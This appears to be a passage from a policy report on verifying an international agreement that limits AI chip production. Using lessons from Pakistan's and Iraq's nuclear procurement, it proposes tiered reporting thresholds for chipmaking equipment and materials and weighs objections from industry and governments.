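In the 1970s Pakistan was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. The centrifuges' motors need inverters, devices that supply electricity at a steady high frequency. Pakistan's agents ordered inverters from a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric, supposedly for a textile mill. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a member of parliament, asked the British government about the order. Britain's own enrichment programme used similar inverters, and the government soon put such inverters under export control.

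The order helped Western governments understand what Pakistan was building, and the United States cut off most aid in 1979. The evidence was persuasive because the inverters suited centrifuges much better than textile mills, and because Pakistan was buying other centrifuge equipment in Europe. But the discovery did not stop the programme. Some inverters had already arrived, and Pakistan's agents then looked for the components in Canada. A Swiss company had also sold Pakistan vacuum valves legally, because the lists at the time did not cover them. A catch-all rule might have prevented that sale.

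Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes shows how a similar inference can go wrong. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and Jordan intercepted a shipment. The tubes were 81 mm across, and the Group's dual-use list covered tubes of aluminium that strong if they were more than 75 mm across, because they can be used for centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin. United Nations rules also barred Iraq from buying them.

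In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate reported that most American agencies saw the tubes as strong evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's analysts agreed. Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and diameter for artillery rockets since the 1980s. The disputed tubes' walls were also much thicker than a good centrifuge rotor needs.

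IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited the rocket factories and studied purchase records and designs. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their investigators then found no sign that Iraq had restarted uranium enrichment.

The analysts who were wrong gave too much weight to whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. They also needed to ask how likely Iraq was to buy the same tubes without a nuclear programme. The tight manufacturing tolerances seemed excessive for a rocket, but Iraqi engineers wanted them to make the rockets more accurate. Secrecy was also weak evidence, because Iraq had to hide even its rocket purchases from the sanctions authorities.

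Inspectors of chip plants could make the same mistake. A Chinese company that bought immersion resist through a front company might be supplying a hidden AI chip fab, or it might be evading American trade restrictions to make phone chips in a declared fab. The purchase would justify an inspection to check which wafers the resist went onto. An exporters' group can't carry out inspections, which is a strong reason for the agreement to provide for them.

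### A three-tier list for chip inputs

An agreement could sort chip inputs into three tiers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals. The first tier would cover items with almost no innocent use outside declared advanced fabs. The second would cover items that both advanced and ordinary fabs use, and the third would cover bulk goods.

For tier 1, the supplier and the buyer would each report every shipment before it left, even a single bottle, because one gallon of EUV resist is enough for about 250 of the reference fab's wafers, or 7,900 good dies.

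For consumables in the other tiers, the threshold could come from a plant a tenth the size of the reference fab:

tier 2 threshold = use per wafer × 1,000 wafers

tier 3 threshold = use per wafer × 12,000 wafers

These are one month's and one year's supply for the smaller plant. In tier 2, buyers and suppliers would report each site's annual deliveries if they exceed the threshold. Routine inspections could begin at ten times the threshold, as they do for Schedule 2. In tier 3, only producers and importers that handle more than the threshold in a year would report, and their governments would pass on national totals.

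Equipment needs a different rule. Even a tiny plant needs at least one of nearly every machine, so members would report every tool. The threshold could be eight for generators, enough for one etch tool with four chambers, and 60 for DUV mask blanks, enough for one design.

The table applies the five tests. "Sets a limit" means that the item caps output but doesn't show how much the plant makes.

| Tier and input | Necessary? | Specific? | Suppliers | Spoils in about a year? | Follows output? | Threshold |
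|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: EUV machines | No | Very | One | No | Sets a limit | Every machine |
| 1: Multi-beam mask writers | No | Very | Two | No | No | Every machine |
| 1: EUV resist | Only with EUV | Very | Three or four | Yes | Yes | Every bottle |
| 1: EUV mask blanks | Only with EUV | Very | Mainly two | If coated with resist | No | Every blank |
| 2: Immersion lithography machines | Yes, without EUV | Partly | Very few | No | Sets a limit | Every machine |
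| 2: Etch and deposition tools | Yes | Partly | Few, more in China | No | Sets a limit | Every tool |
| 2: Generators for etch tools | Yes | Partly | Several | No | Sets a limit | 8 |
| 2: 300 mm wafers | Yes | Hardly | Five large ones outside China | No | Exactly | 1,000 |
| 2: ArF immersion resist | Yes, without EUV | Partly | Few, mostly Japanese | Yes | Yes | 60 litres |
| 2: Focus rings | Yes | Hardly | Many | No | Roughly | 5 |
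| 2: DUV mask blanks | Yes | Hardly | Few | If coated with resist | No | 60 |
| 3: i-line and KrF resist | Yes | Hardly | Several | Roughly | Yes | 720 litres |
| 3: Nitrogen trifluoride | Probably | Hardly | Several | No | Roughly | 12 tonnes |
| 3: Tungsten hexafluoride | Probably | Hardly | Several, more in China | No | Roughly | 50 kg |
| 3: Neon | Yes | Partly | Fewer than 20 purifying plants | No | Weakly | 19,000 litres |
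| 3: Chip-grade polysilicon | Yes | Hardly | Mainly two | No | Roughly | 1.5 tonnes |

A plant without EUV would need nothing in tier 1, so detecting one would depend heavily on tier 2. Wafers belong in tier 2 even though every chipmaker buys them, because inspectors can count them exactly. Neon is more specific to lithography than most gases, but a small plant that recycled 90% of its neon could stay well below the threshold.

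The thresholds also leave room for cheating. A buyer could take 999 wafers a year without reporting them, enough for about 31,000 good dies. Twelve such buyers could supply the smaller plant, and about 120 could supply the reference fab. Suppliers should therefore add up sales by delivery address and report the total of their small sales. Britain collects similar data for chemicals. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says that the department sets no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and that 253 organisations reported amounts below the Convention's thresholds in 2025.

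### Objections from companies and governments

Chipmakers and their suppliers would object to the burden, since thousands of honest companies might have to report to help inspectors find one cheat. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the burden is bearable. Britain's authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, and the country received five inspections in 2025. In the chip scheme, most buyers of bulk goods would report nothing, and a few suppliers would do most of the work for tier 1.

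Inspecting 18% of the world's 424 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers each year, the rate for Schedule 2 sites, would take about 76 visits. At the 2024 average of 18 inspector-days per Schedule 2 visit, that would be about 1,400 inspector-days, or 39% of what the OPCW used for all its inspections that year. Chip plants are large and complicated, so the real figure could be several times higher, but the inspections would still cost little compared with the industry's revenue.

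Suppliers also have secrets to protect, because a list of customers and quantities would show a rival which fabs were expanding. The Convention partly addresses this by limiting what other governments can see. A member can ask for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites and their chemicals, but the rules do not entitle it to the quantities. The OPCW also keeps some information highly protected, and its public reports still do not name one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons. Reporting in ranges would protect tier 3 producers, but it would be useless for tier 2. If a resist maker reported only that it had sold a fab between 1,000 and 10,000 litres, that range could be wide enough to hide the reference fab's whole supply.

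Producers outside the agreement are a harder problem. The Convention can ban Schedule 2 trade with non-members because nearly every country has joined, so a state that stays out loses most of its suppliers. A new chip agreement would have fewer members. If Japan stayed out, a ban on buying its EUV resist would hurt honest fabs more than a cheat, who could ignore it. Members could instead permit the trade but require buyers to declare every purchase from a non-member. They could also require end-use certificates for exports to non-members, although a certificate is only a promise. These limits are a reason to recruit the governments of the main tier 1 suppliers before the agreement begins. Japan, the Netherlands and Austria are the most important for EUV machines, mask writers, resist and mask blanks.

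Lists of technology also go out of date. The Convention had been in force for 22 years when its members first changed its schedules, in 2019, to add the Novichok nerve agents. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) is faster and publishes changes to its lists after each annual meeting. A chip agreement could let a technical committee update its lists every year, and could describe items by what they do. "Any material that records a pattern from 13.5 nm light" would include dry resist, which a list of liquid resists would miss. Thresholds would also need revision. If better algorithms meant that 10,000 dies were enough for a serious violation, a limit of 1,000 wafers would be about three times too high.

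The hardest objection to answer seems to be that reporting would serve trade rivalry. The United States already restricts chip tools for China, and Chinese companies would fear that their declarations could help American officials choose the next target for restrictions. Requiring the same declarations from American, Taiwanese and Korean fabs would help, and the inspectorate could keep purchase records away from national licensing offices. But officials may still leak those records, and under any treaty, each government would still know what its own companies had reported to it.

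An agreement could reduce this fear by copying the Additional Protocol's export reports and leaving out the Suppliers Group's denial notices. Denial notices make sense for a group that exists to stop dangerous sales, but in a chip agreement they could turn one government's commercial restriction into a refusal by many, giving Chinese fabs another reason to switch to domestic suppliers. Members would record ordinary sales and let them go ahead, but could still block a sale when inspectors had evidence of a hidden fab.
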